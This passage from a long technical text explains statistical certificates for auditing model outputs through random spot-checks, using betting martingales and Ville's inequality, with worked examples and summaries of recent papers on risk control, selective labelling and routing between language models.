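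The simulation result gives little information about feedback, because the system receives feedback only from detected violations and the event covers only records in which none has been detected yet. The support for the certificate under retraining comes from the proof, which holds however the system uses the results of earlier checks.

The simulation also makes it possible to see exactly where the 5% allowance goes. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, turn Ville's inequality into an equation. For a threshold b and a fixed number of steps, they divide the gambler's initial $1 into four parts:

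1 = b × P(he reaches b) + overshoot + expected losses from unfavourable odds + capital left below b.

The overshoot is the average amount by which he passes the threshold, counting runs that never reach it as zero. The last term is the average capital at the end of the runs that stayed below b, counting all other runs as zero.

The threshold b is $20 here. The gambler holds $19.11 after 28 missed violations and $21.23 after 29, so he passes the threshold by $1.23, with probability 0.0471. The first part is 20 × 0.0471 = 0.942 and the overshoot is 1.23 × 0.0471 = 0.058, which add up to the whole dollar. The third part is zero because the odds are fair, and the fourth is negligible because almost every run has either passed the threshold or lost everything. The difference between 5% and 4.71% is all due to overshoot, which arises because violations come in whole numbers.

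For a better model, the last part is the largest. Suppose a record in the running example contains exactly 100 violations. The gambler ends with $7.54 in 13.3% of audits and with nothing in the others. He never reaches $20, so all of the initial dollar is capital left below the threshold. The probability of a false certificate is zero, because "at most 148" is true of a record with 100 violations. The auditor uses up his error allowance only on records with enough violations to reach the limit.

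### After the first detection

When a check finds a violation, the gambler's capital drops to zero. Ville's inequality still applies, but zero is below 20 whether the record contains one violation or 20,000, so the auditor can no longer get a limit on V from the inequality. Kang and colleagues then call the certificate vacuous. The detection also doesn't show that V is above 148.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* calls staking everything "betting the farm" and advises against it, because capital that has reached zero can't grow again however strong the later evidence is. In an audit, this strategy gives the lowest limit while no violation has been detected, but no limit after one has. The auditor can't fix this by giving the gambler a new dollar after the detection and carrying on as before, because the second game would need its own share of the error allowance.

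The limit still holds for the part of the record before the first detection. If that detection comes at output 12,000, the 11,999 outputs before it contain at most 148 violations, with the same 95% confidence. The last moment before a detection can be identified only in hindsight, but Ville's inequality also covers such times, as *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) confirms. Output 12,000 is a known violation, and the zero-detection certificate places no limit on the 8,000 outputs after it. The best available limit for the whole record is therefore 148 + 1 + 8,000 = 8,149 violations, or 41% of the 20,000 outputs.

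## The bound after violations have been detected

If the gambler stakes only part of his capital, a detected violation reduces that capital but does not eliminate it, and the auditor can still use what remains to bound V.

### A gambler who keeps something back

Kang and colleagues control the size of the stake with a number λ > 0, which the auditor fixes before he sees any results. From it he calculates

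c = 1 − p + p·e^(−λ),

which is slightly below 1. Each time an accepted output is a violation, the gambler bets that the coin will miss it. If it does, his capital grows by the factor 1/c. If the coin sends the violation to the reference, his capital shrinks by the factor e^(−λ)/c, which is below 1 but never zero. He still stakes nothing on correct outputs.

With λ = ln 2 and p = 0.02, e^(−λ) is one half and c is 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. A missed violation then multiplies his capital by 1.0101 and a detected one by 0.5051, so he is staking about 49.5% of what he has. For the six outputs used earlier to illustrate the zero-detection certificate, the two strategies compare like this:

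| Output | Violation? | Checked? | Capital, staking everything | Capital, λ = ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 2 | yes | no | 1.0204 | 1.0101 |
| 3 | no | yes | 1.0204 | 1.0101 |
| 4 | yes | no | 1.0412 | 1.0203 |
| 5 | yes | yes | 0 | 0.5153 |
| 6 | yes | no | 0 | 0.5205 |

To see that this game is fair, suppose he holds M when the next violation arrives. His expected capital after the coin is

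(1 − p) × M/c + p × M·e^(−λ)/c = M × (1 − p + p·e^(−λ))/c = M,

because the expression in brackets is c. In the example, 0.98 × 1.0101 + 0.02 × 0.5051 = 1. As before, the calculation uses only the probability of the coin.

After V violations, of which the checks have found D, the capital has picked up the factor 1/c a total of V times and the factor e^(−λ) a total of D times:

M = e^(−λD) · c^(−V).

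This is a test martingale, so by Ville's inequality it stays below 1/η at all times with probability at least 1 − η. Taking logarithms and solving for V gives

V < (λD + ln(1/η)) / (−ln c).

Suppose the checks in the running example find three violations. With λ = ln 2, the right-hand side is (2.079 + 2.996)/0.01005 = 504.98, so the record contains at most 504 violations, or 2.5% of the 20,000 outputs. Subtracting the three known ones leaves at most 501 undetected.

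After a single detection at output 12,000, the zero-detection certificate's limit for the whole record was 8,149. With λ = ln 2, the limit after one detection is 367, wherever in the record the detection occurs.

### The choice of λ

As a function of D, the limit is a straight line. It starts at ln(1/η)/(−ln c) and rises by λ/(−ln c) with every detection. In the running example it takes these values:

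| Detections | Zero-detection certificate | λ = 1 | λ = ln 2 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 | 235 | 298 | 576 |
| 1 | none | 314 | 367 | 634 |
| 2 | none | 392 | 436 | 691 |
| 3 | none | 471 | 504 | 749 |
| 5 | none | 628 | 642 | 865 |
| 10 | none | 1,021 | 987 | 1,153 |
| 30 | none | 2,593 | 2,367 | 2,308 |

With a large λ, the gambler stakes more, so his capital grows quickly while the coins miss. The limit is then low if nothing is detected, but each detection takes much of his capital and raises the limit steeply. As λ grows without bound, he stakes everything and the certificate becomes the zero-detection one. With a small λ, his capital grows slowly, so the limit starts high but rises less with each detection. The rise per detection can't fall below 1/p, which is 50 here, because a 2% check finds one violation in 50 on average.

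For small p, the λ that gives the lowest limit at a particular D is approximately the solution of

e^λ − 1 − λ = ln(1/η)/D.

At 95% confidence, the λ that gives the lowest limit is 1.75 for one detection, 1.15 for three, 0.69 for ten and 0.42 for thirty. The auditor therefore needs to estimate how many detections to expect. If a pilot suggests a violation fraction near 0.5%, he can expect about 100 violations and two detections, and a λ a little above 1 is suitable. A rough estimate is enough, because the limit changes little near the best λ. After three detections, for example, the lowest limit that any λ gives is 468, and λ = 1 gives 471.

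The auditor has to make this guess in advance. If he waited to see D and then picked the best λ, he would report 148 with no detections and 284 with one. On a record with at least 285 violations, one of these two limits is false in 5.9% of audits, and the limits for higher D would add to that. Changing λ halfway through doesn't help either. The game would stay fair, but the gambler's capital would depend on how many violations came before the change and how many came after, and the auditor can't see either number.

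Using a single λ also keeps the limit too high on long records. If violations keep arriving, D settles near pV, and the limit settles near pλ/(−ln c) times the true V. The limit therefore stays 38% too high for λ = ln 2 and 57% too high for λ = 1, however many outputs the auditor collects. Howard and colleagues describe the same defect in other time-uniform bounds built from one value of λ, where the width doesn't shrink to zero as the sample grows.

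### A number of detections fixed in advance

An auditor who can say beforehand how many detections he wants to tolerate can get a lower limit. Call this number d, and let B be the number of heads in v independent tosses of a coin that shows heads with probability p. Then for every whole number v,

P(at some time V ≥ v and D ≤ d) ≤ P(B ≤ d).

To prove this, suppose that at some time the record contains at least v violations and the checks have found at most d. D never falls, so it was also at most d just after the draw for the v-th violation. The event can therefore occur only if at most d of the first v violations went to the reference. Each goes to the reference with probability p, whatever happened to the earlier ones, so the number that do has the same distribution as B. If the record ends before the v-th violation, the event has not occurred, and adding imaginary draws for the missing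 violations can't lower the right-hand side.

With d = 0 the right-hand side is (1 − p)^v, which gives the zero-detection certificate. With d = 3 and p = 0.02, the probability of at most three detections is 5.02% for 385 violations and 4.95% for 386. The auditor can therefore certify that there are at most 385 violations as long as D is no more than three. After three detections, this limit is well below the 471 that λ = 1 gives. But it is still 385 when the checks find nothing, where λ = 1 gives 235, and there is no limit after a fourth detection.

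The same calculation gives limits of 148, 235 and 312 for d = 0, 1 and 2. It's tempting to watch the record and always quote the limit for the current number of detections. On a record with at least 386 violations, an auditor who does this is wrong at some point if the checks find

- none of the first 149 violations,
- at most one of the first 236,
- at most two of the first 313, or
- at most three of the first 386.

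Each of these has a probability just under 5%. They overlap, but the chance that at least one of them happens is 10.7%, and the limits for four or more detections would raise it further.

The auditor may choose d after seeing D in one situation, when the violations are settled before any draw and he looks only once, at the end. V is then a constant, and his limit is false only when D falls below a certain value, which happens with probability at most 5%. This is Clopper and Pearson's argument, applied to a finished record. The argument fails if the results of checks can influence later outputs, even if he looks only once, at the end. An operator who sees the results could stop committing violations once the quoted limit has become false, so that it is still false when the auditor looks.

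### What repeated looks do to an ordinary limit

The jump from 5% to 10.7% is an instance of a problem that medical statisticians have long had to deal with. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often a trial of two equally good treatments would show a "significant" difference if the organisers applied an ordinary 5% test several times as the data came in:

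| Looks at the data | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With unlimited looks the chance is 100%. His figures assume a normally distributed response and equally spaced looks, but he expected broadly similar results for other kinds of data. Repeated looks were common. In a survey he reports, researchers had analysed the results of 33 of 40 cancer trials while the trial was still running, and 22 of the 38 trials whose respondents answered a question about stopping rules had none.

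Recent simulations also show that repeated testing produces more false findings. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports simulated surveys in which people choose between invented profiles, such as two political candidates. The profiles had no influence on the choice, and the researchers tested for an effect after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. An ordinary 5% test found a non-existent effect at some point in about 35% of the surveys, while the rate for a test designed for continuous monitoring stayed below 5%. In *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022), even an interval designed for data with extreme values exceeded its error allowance early on when the researchers monitored it continuously.

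Pocock's remedy was to make each test stricter. For ten looks, a threshold of 1.06% at each one keeps the overall error at 5%. This works well if the auditor can commit in advance to a number of looks. An auditor whose dashboard updates after every output would need a plan for 20,000 looks, and a new one if the record grew longer. The λ certificate requires no such plan, but its limit is higher. In the running example, the limit is 471 after three detections, whereas a single look at a fixed set of violations would have given 385.

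### Dividing the error allowance

No single certificate is best for every outcome, so an auditor may want several. As with several tolerances, he can divide the error allowance η among them beforehand. The chance that any of them fails is then at most η, so he can use whichever gives the lowest limit. Kang and colleagues allow the same division for several values of λ and for subgroups.

Suppose he assigns 2.5% to the zero-detection certificate and 2.5% to the one with λ = 1. The limit for a clean record is then 182, compared with 148 if he had assigned the whole allowance to the zero-detection certificate. After one detection he switches to the other certificate, which gives a limit of 368, rising to 525 after three. If he is fairly confident that the record will be clean, he can assign 4% to the zero-detection certificate and 1% to the other. The limit is then 159 for a clean record, 440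 after one detection and 597 after three. Splitting the allowance raises the limits only a little because they depend on the allowance only through its logarithm. With λ = ln 2, halving the allowance raises the limit by the same amount as one more detection.

Certifying subgroups separately takes more checks. Suppose the 20,000 outputs went to five customers, 4,000 to each, and every customer wants a certificate. If each certificate gets a 1% share, the zero-detection limit is 227 violations per customer, which is 5.7% of a customer's outputs but only 1.1% of the whole record. The limit is a count that doesn't shrink with the size of the group, so to certify a low rate for each customer, the auditor needs about as many checks per customer as he would otherwise need in total. However, a detection among one customer's outputs leaves the other four certificates intact. The five limits add up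 to 1,135, so an auditor who also wants to certify the whole record should reserve a separate share for it.

Ignoring the number of claims can be as harmful as ignoring the number of looks. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) reports simulations that estimated the risk for 40 types of case at once, all placed exactly on a decision boundary. With ordinary 95% intervals, at least one interval wrongly excluded the boundary in 18.9% of simulations with a single look and 76.2% with 20 looks. A band designed to cover all cases and looks together failed in only 0.4% to 0.5%. The study attributes the band's conservatism to the strong dependence among the cases and looks. An auditor who divides η can expect his bounds to be somewhat more conservative than necessary too, because his certificates use the same draws and tend to fail together.

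### Averaging the gamblers

When all the certificates concern the same V, the auditor can avoid part of this waste by dividing the gambler's initial dollar instead of the allowance. Two gamblers get 50 cents each. One stakes everything, and the other bets with λ = 1. Their combined capital starts at $1, never falls below zero and stays the same in expectation, so it is again a test martingale. The auditor applies Ville's inequality once, to the total, with the full allowance of 5%.

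Averaging the two gamblers' capital never gives a higher limit than dividing the allowance in the same proportions. With a 2.5% share, a certificate rules out a value of V when its own gambler would have turned $1 into $40, or 50 cents into $20. The combined capital is at least as large as either gambler's, so it has reached $20 by then, possibly earlier. On a clean record, averaging gives a limit of 170, compared with 182 from dividing. After a detection, the first gambler has nothing left and the two methods give the same limit. Averaging can't replace division for subgroups or tolerances, because each has its own V and requires a separate statement.

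He can also average over a whole range of stakes. A gambler with parameter λ behaves as if each violation had a chance

q = p·e^(−λ)/c

of being checked, where the true chance is p. For λ = ln 2 this is 1.01%, for λ = 1 it is 0.75%, and for the gambler who stakes everything it is zero. Giving equal weight to all values of q between 0 and p produces the capital

M = P(B₊ ≥ D + 1) / [p · (V + 1) · P(B = D)],

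where B counts the heads in V tosses and B₊ the heads in V + 1 tosses, each with probability p. A spreadsheet can find the largest V for which M is still below 20. Ville's gambler, who put (r + 1)/(n + 2) of his capital on heads, was using the same idea, since his rule amounts to an equal-weight average over every possible bias of the coin. Howard and colleagues call it the method of mixtures and prove that any weights fixed in advance will do. They also give ready-made formulas, including one for yes-or-no outcomes with weights from a beta distribution.

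In the running example, the equal-weight average gives these limits:

| Detections | Equal-weight average | λ = 1 | λ = ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 223 | 235 | 298 |
| 3 | 530 | 471 | 504 |
| 100 | about 6,670 | 8,095 | 7,194 |

The average gives a lower limit than either single value of λ when the record has no violations or many, and a somewhat higher one in between. Howard and colleagues point out that tightening any time-uniform bound in one place loosens it in another. The average also corrects the defect of the straight line, because the ratio of its limit to the true V approaches 1 as detections accumulate. An auditor who expects a handful of detections should still choose a single λ near 1, which is simpler and gives a lower limit in that range. The average is better for an auditor who has no idea how good the model is.

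### The bound in simulation

Kang and colleagues used λ = ln 2 and p = 0.10 in the feedback simulation described earlier, where the bound failed in 3.41% of records (95% interval 3.16% to 3.67%). They also enumerated every possible course of a ten-step adaptive audit and confirmed that the gambler's expected capital stays at exactly 1.

The failure rate is 3.41%, but an auditor can't count on it staying that far below 5%. With these settings c is 0.95, so a missed violation multiplies the gambler's capital by 1.053. He can pass the $20 threshold by at most $1.05, and this overshoot alone could lower the failure rate only to 4.75%. Since the game is fair, the rest of the gap must come from records that ended while he was still below the threshold. The runs that reached $20 account for at most 72 cents of his initial dollar, so at least 28 cents were in runs still below $20 when the records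 stopped after 1,024 steps. In longer records of the same kind, some of those runs would have reached $20, and the failure rate would have been closer to 5%.

The average limit of 99.2%, against a true violation fraction of 74.5%, would be useless in practice, but the gap follows from the settings. Each detection adds 13.5 violations to the limit. With 74.5 violations in every 100 accepted outputs, the checks find about 7.45, and these alone raise the limit to 101%, before the starting value of 58 violations is added. The researchers cap the limit at 100%, so it provides almost no information for a typical record.

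Suppose a good model has violations in 1% of its outputs, with the same p and λ. After 1,000 accepted outputs, the auditor expects one detection, and the limit is 71 violations, or 7.1%. After 20,000, the auditor expects 20 detections, and the limit is 328, or 1.6%. Most of the gap between the 7.1% limit and the true 1% rate comes from the starting value, which becomes a smaller share of the record as the record grows.

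However, simulating a good model would not have tested validity well. The limit can't be false before the 59th violation, so a simulation with ten violations per record would have shown no failures even if the theorem were wrong. Kang and colleagues made the model very bad, which gave the gambler hundreds of bets that could have revealed an unfair game.

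## Unequal checking probabilities and graded errors

A model's errors tend to be concentrated where its reported confidence is low, where the input is unusual, or where several models give different outputs. An auditor with about 400 reference calls can use more of them in these places, provided that every output has some chance of being checked and the auditor records that chance before the draw. This raises the limit on V, because the outputs that look safe then get fewer checks.

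### The zero-detection bound with unequal probabilities

Let p_j be the probability that the auditor checks output j. He may calculate it from anything he has before the draw, such as the output itself, the model's confidence or the results of earlier checks. The true error of the output must add nothing to this, so the independence condition becomes

P(check | history, output, acceptance, error) = p_j.

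The game of the gambler who stakes everything stays fair if his odds follow these probabilities, so that his capital is multiplied by 1/(1 − p_j) when violation j escapes. While D = 0, his capital is the product of these factors over all violations so far. As before, Ville's inequality then gives, at all times with probability at least 1 − η,

the sum of −ln(1 − p_j) over all violations < ln(1/η).

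The right-hand side, which is 2.996 at 95% confidence, limits the total contribution from all violations. Each violation contributes −ln(1 − p_j), or roughly p_j when p_j is small. If all the probabilities are equal, the inequality reduces to the earlier limit on V.

Suppose the auditor in the running example classes 2,000 of the 20,000 outputs as suspicious. He checks these with probability 11% and the other 18,000 with probability 1%. The average is still 2%, and he still expects 400 checks, 220 of them among the suspicious outputs. A suspicious violation now uses 0.1165 of the budget and any other violation only 0.01005. If no check finds a violation, these are the largest numbers that fit:

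| Violations among the suspicious outputs | Most violations among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 298 | 298 |
| 5 | 240 | 245 |
| 10 | 182 | 192 |
| 20 | 66 | 86 |
| 25 | 8 | 33 |

The auditor can't tell which row applies, so he has to certify the worst one. The limit on V rises from 148 to 298, or 1.49% of the record, although he makes as many checks as before. He would get the same limit by checking every output with probability 1%, so the extra checks on suspicious outputs don't lower it.

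The certificate that remains valid after detections changes in the same way. Its constant c becomes c_j = 1 − p_j + p_j·e^(−λ), and the sum of −ln c_j over all violations stays below λD + ln(1/η). With λ = ln 2 and one detection, the limit can be as high as 735 violations, compared with 367 when every output has a 2% chance of being checked.

### Why confident outputs still need random checks

Outputs with p_j = 0 use none of the budget, so the record could contain any number of violations among them. There is a further reason to check confident cases when a system adjusts its own thresholds. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that uses a score requiring few resources to accept some of a language model's responses and reject others, and refers the doubtful ones to a more resource-intensive verifier. If the system never sent confident cases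 to the verifier, its threshold could drift until it accepted nearly everything, and no verifier result would show that the threshold was wrong. The paper's algorithm therefore also refers confident cases with a small probability, and weights each result by the inverse of that probability.

In a test of the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, a model filled in one digit at a time. With a 1% target for both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, the system solved 43.1% of the puzzles with 2.87 reference checks per puzzle. Checking every step solved 44.2% with 5.32 checks per puzzle, while using the score alone, without reference checks, solved 33.6%.

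Their guarantee applies to the realised run and assumes nothing about the inputs, which may even depend on earlier results. It limits the share of wrong responses that the system accepts without checking, over a number of steps fixed in advance. The limit is the target plus a margin that grows as the lowest checking probability falls. With a lowest checking probability of 2% and a 5% allowance, the main term of the margin shrinks to five percentage points only after about 175,000 wrong responses. When checks are rare, the guarantee is therefore much weaker than the Sudoku results might suggest.

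### When targeting helps

Targeting suspicious outputs helps find violations, even though it raises the limit when none turn up. Suppose the record contains 100 violations, 80 of them among the suspicious outputs. The targeted plan finds nine on average, while checking every output with 2% probability finds two. Targeting also reduces the chance of missing them all from 13.3% to about 1 in 14,000. An auditor who mainly wants to discover a bad model early, or to collect errors for retraining, should target.

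Checking suspicious outputs more often also lowers the limit on the number of violations, given an assumption about where they occur. If at least 80% of them are among the suspicious outputs, a record without detections contains at most 31. Even a weak assumption gives a lower limit than the uniform plan, because the two plans give the same limit when about a tenth of the violations fall in the suspicious tenth of outputs, as would be expected if the score carried no information. But the certificate then depends on this assumption. Retraining or a change in the inputs could make it false, and checks that find no violations can't confirm it.

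Unequal harm is a better reason, because it needs no assumption about where the errors are. Suppose the 2,000 outputs are large payments, and a wrong one does 11.6 times as much damage as a wrong small payment. Under the targeted plan, it also uses up 11.6 times as much of the budget, so a clean record limits the total damage to that of 298 wrong small payments. Under the uniform plan, a clean record still permits 148 violations. If these were all large payments, they would do as much damage as about 1,700 wrong small ones.

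### Errors measured between 0 and 1

Counting violations gives an error just above the tolerance the same weight as a much larger one. The auditor can instead give each output a loss between 0 and 1, for example the share of a document's facts that a summary gets wrong. The goal is then to show that the average loss over the record is below a target rate α. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, this average is the violation fraction R.

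He sees a loss only when he checks the output. If he averaged the losses he saw, suspicious outputs would count too heavily, because he is more likely to check them. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each observed loss by the probability of the check and counting zero for every unchecked output. An output with a loss of 0.3 and a checking probability of 2% contributes 0.3/0.02 = 15 if he checks it and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, its true loss. The method goes back at least to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson on sampling from finite populations.

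The average is right, but single contributions are very uneven. To turn them into a certificate, the auditor can again use a gambler, who this time bets that the model is good. Write Z_t for the weighted loss of output t. The gambler starts with $1, and each output multiplies his capital by

1 + λ_t(α − Z_t).

Here λ_t is the auditor's stake, which he chooses before the output arrives and may change from one output to the next. (It has a different role from the fixed λ in the certificate that survives detections.) His capital grows a little when Z_t is zero and falls a lot when a check reveals a serious loss. If the model's expected loss is α or more at every step, the mean of α − Z_t is zero or negative, so his capital can't grow in expectation. By Ville's inequality, it then reaches 1/η with probability at most η. If it reaches 1/η, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the expected loss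 is α or more.

### Why rare checks force small stakes

The gambler's stake must be small enough that his capital can't fall below zero. The worst case is a loss of 1 on an output with checking probability p, which gives a weighted loss of 1/p. The factor 1 + λ(α − 1/p) stays at or above zero only if

λ ≤ 1/(1/p − α),

which is close to p when α is small. With p = 0.02 and α = 1%, the largest stake is about 0.02. Each output with a weighted loss of zero then multiplies his capital by 1 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 1.0002.

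At this rate he needs about 15,000 outputs without an observed loss to turn $1 into $20, and the auditor checks about 300 of them. In general, he needs about ln(1/η)/(pα) outputs, so the auditor makes about ln(1/η)/α checks, which doesn't depend on p. Checking half as often doubles the number of outputs he needs but doesn't change the number of checks. The zero-detection certificate requires almost the same number of outputs, since 148 violations are 1% of 14,800 outputs.

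The gambler chooses his stake before he sees which kind of output comes next, so the lowest checking probability limits how much he can stake. Under the plan with 11% and 1%, he can stake only about 0.01. He holds $7.39 after 20,000 clean outputs and needs about 30,000, or 600 checks. This is the same doubling that raised the limit on V from 148 to 298.

Graded losses make the largest stake less dangerous. At p = 0.02, the gambler loses about 30% of his capital when a check finds a loss of 0.3, and he loses everything only when it finds a loss of 1. If he expects some total failures, he can stake half as much. Each total failure then halves his capital, but he needs a clean record twice as long.

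### Choosing which labels to buy

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, combined this betting process with labels bought at varying probabilities. Their typical case is a classifier that returns a set of possible answers for each image. A larger set is more likely to contain the right answer but is less useful, so they look for the smallest sets that miss the right answer at most a fraction α of the time. For each image, their system calculates a probability and buys the expert's label with that probability.

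They also worked out which checking probabilities make the gambler's capital grow fastest for a given average number of labels, using a simplified formula for the growth. If the auditor also has the best possible prediction of the loss, each probability should be proportional to the standard deviation of the loss, given what he can see before the check. When errors are rare and the loss is either 0 or 1, this standard deviation is close to the square root of the error probability, so an output that is 100 times as likely to be wrong should get about ten times the chance of a check.

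The plan with 11% and 1% suits suspicious outputs that are 121 times as likely to be wrong as the rest. If the error rates are 6.05% and 0.05%, for example, the variance of the weighted losses is less than a third of what it would be if the auditor checked every output with probability 2%. If the suspicion score is uninformative and both groups have the same error rate, the variance is 1.8 times as high as under the uniform plan. A bad score therefore makes the estimate less precise, but the guarantee still holds.

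The auditor can lower the variance further by predicting each output's loss before the draw, perhaps from the model's own stated probabilities, and weighting only the difference between the observed and predicted loss. This difference is small when the prediction is accurate. A poor prediction makes the gambler's wealth grow more slowly, but the game stays fair because the prediction cancels out on average.

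In their experiments, Xu and colleagues set α to 10% and labelled 30% of the inputs on average, compared with 2% in the running example. They ran 100 simulations of 2,500 labels each, and runs of 3,000 labels on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the same number of labels, the targeted policies came closer to the best threshold than policies that labelled every input or a random 30%. The share of runs with an unsafe threshold stayed within the 5% allowance.

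### Future inputs or the realised record

Xu and colleagues assume that all inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and their guarantee bounds the expected loss on a new draw. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses a similar definition and distinguishes two sources of randomness. The loss is averaged over a new test input, while the confidence refers to the whole sequence of labelled data used to choose the threshold.

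The same betting process can also certify the realised record, without any assumption about the inputs, if the gambler keeps his stake constant. Let ℓ_t be the actual loss of output t, whether or not the auditor checks it. Once ℓ_t is settled, only the draw is still random, and the expected factor is

1 + λ(α − ℓ_t) ≤ e^(λ(α − ℓ_t)).

Dividing each factor by the right-hand side gives a process that can't grow in expectation, whatever the losses are. After n outputs with total loss L, this process equals the gambler's capital times e^(λ(L − nα)), and by Ville's inequality it stays below 1/η at all times with probability at least 1 − η. While it does, if the capital has reached 1/η, then e^(λ(L − nα)) must be below 1, so the average loss in the record, L/n, is below the target rate α.

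A changing stake would give a weighted average in which outputs with larger stakes count more. An auditor who wants a plain average over the finished record therefore cannot adjust his bets.

### Routing questions to a costly reasoning mode

Language models can often answer a question directly or reason at length first. Reasoning first is usually more accurate but uses many more tokens (the units of text a model processes). In *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used weighted losses and betting to choose between these two modes. Both were Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters.

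The cheap model answers every question and produces an uncertainty score. If the score is at or above a threshold, the costly model also answers, and its answer replaces the cheap one. Below the threshold, this happens only with a small known probability, and these random calls show how often the cheap answers are worse. The costly model is the reference, so the loss measures disagreement with its answer, whether or not that answer is true.

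A higher threshold saves more calls but lets through more errors. The system runs a separate betting game for each candidate threshold and moves up the list as long as every game so far has reached 1/η. It doesn't have to divide η among the games, because raising the threshold can only add losses. To choose an unsafe threshold, the system must first pass the lowest unsafe one, and the chance of that is at most η.

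With a target loss of 0.08 and an error allowance of 10%, the system sent 18.99% of questions to the costly model and saved 41.37% of the tokens. The test stream combined Magpie, a collection of open-ended instructions, with the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, although the paper's introduction gives the same figures for Magpie alone. The saving in tokens is much smaller than the saving in calls because the cheap model still answers every question. If the questions sent to the costly model were of average length, the cheap model used about 40% of the tokens the costly model would have needed to answer every question. The loose target reduces the number of checks needed, since about ln(10)/0.08, or 29, checks are enough to rule out a loss of 8% if none finds an error.

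Yu and colleagues also tried the same weighted losses with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that doesn't tighten when the losses are small. That version sent almost every question to the costly model. The betting version sent 47.04% of questions on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects.

Their main theorem bounds the expected loss on a new question, assuming that questions are independent draws from one distribution. A second theorem allows any stream of questions but requires the system to divide η among the thresholds. It bounds a weighted average of the expected losses, each conditional on the past, that the current threshold would have produced if it had applied from the start. Because the threshold changed along the way, this is not the average loss of the answers that users received. For changing streams, the researchers still recommend the rule from the first theorem,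 because it saves more calls and kept the loss below the target in their experiments, but no theorem covers this use.

### Mixing AI labels with expert labels

A fixed dataset is simpler, because no check can influence a later item. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) start with such a dataset, where each item has an AI label and an uncertainty score. They draw items at random, collect expert labels for some of them with known probabilities, and use the weighted losses to bound the error that would remain at each possible uncertainty threshold. Experts then label every item above the chosen threshold, and the rest keep their AI labels.

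The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − η, the average loss of the final labels on the realised dataset is at most α. The only randomness is in the method's own draws, so the items may come from any source and need not resemble each other. But the AI labels must be fixed before the draws, and the auditor looks only once, at the end, so the method doesn't cover a stream of items during which the model is retrained.

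The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times with a target error of 5% and an allowance of 5%:

| Task | AI model | Error of AI labels alone | Expert labels saved | 95th percentile of final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | GPT-4o | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.10% |
| Misinformation | GPT-4o | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.80% |
| Stance on global warming | GPT-4o | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.57% |
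| ImageNet photographs | ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.73% |

The savings depend on how well the uncertainty score separates right labels from wrong ones, as well as on the model's accuracy. The image classifier made more errors than GPT-4o on misinformation, yet it saved three times as large a share of the expert labels. For the articles, Candès and colleagues also trained a router that chose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and adjusted their scores. It saved 41.6% of the expert labels, while the two models on their own saved 13.8% and 8.4%.

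A fixed cut-off can save more expert labels, but it doesn't control the error. On the global warming data, accepting every AI label with an uncertainty below 10% saved 62.5% of the expert labels and left an error of 10.1%. The method itself needs a bound that is valid at the sample size used. For predicted protein structures, the researchers used a normal approximation, and the 95th percentile of the error was 0.367, slightly above the target of 0.36.

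Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, give a weaker guarantee for a similar task. They keep only the AI labels that pass a statistical test and limit the expected share of false labels among those kept. A 5% limit would allow a method that left 10% false labels in half of its runs and none in the other half. They also assume that the items with known labels and the remaining items are independent draws from the same distribution, which is reasonable if the auditor picks the first group at random from the whole collection.

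### Estimation factors

The method of Zhang and colleagues for spot-checking quantum states also handles graded quantities in a realised record, and it works trial by trial. They derive lower bounds, but reversing the sign turns these into upper bounds on a loss. The auditor chooses a number β > 0 before the audit. He also sets two multipliers for each output, t if he leaves it unchecked and T(ℓ) if he checks it and finds the loss ℓ. These are the estimation factors. They have to satisfy one inequality for every possible loss:

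(1 − p) · t · e^(βℓ) + p · T(ℓ) ≤ 1.

The left-hand side is the expected factor by which a gambler's capital is multiplied in one step. With probability 1 − p the auditor doesn't check the output, and the factor is t·e^(βℓ), which the auditor can't calculate without seeing ℓ. With probability p the auditor checks the output and can calculate the factor, T(ℓ). Since the expected factor is at most 1 at every step, the expected capital can't grow over the audit.

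After the last output, the capital is the product of all the known multipliers times e^(βS), where S is the total loss of the unchecked outputs. It is below 1/η with probability at least 1 − η, so

S < (ln(1/η) − ln(product of the known multipliers))/β.

For a given β and t, the best T(ℓ) is the largest one that the inequality allows. In the running example, with t = 1 and β = −ln(0.98), a check that finds no loss has a multiplier of 1. If all checks are clean, the product is 1 and the limit on the total unchecked loss is 148.28, the same as in the zero-detection certificate. If one check finds a loss of 0.3 and the rest are clean, that check has a multiplier of 0.702 and the limit rises to 165.8. A check that finds a loss of 1 has a multiplier of 0, which makes the product 0 and leaves the certificate with no finite limit.

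The auditor may change both t and the checking probability from one output to the next, using everything he has seen so far. He can't change β, because the unknown losses would then no longer combine into a single sum.

As with simple violations, the same limit applies to the realised losses of the unchecked outputs and to their expected losses given the past. It requires only the free-choice assumption and a known maximum loss. Zhang and colleagues state it for a fixed number of trials but allow the experimenter to stop early. Because the capital can't grow in expectation at any step, Ville's inequality would also make the limit valid at all times up to that number.

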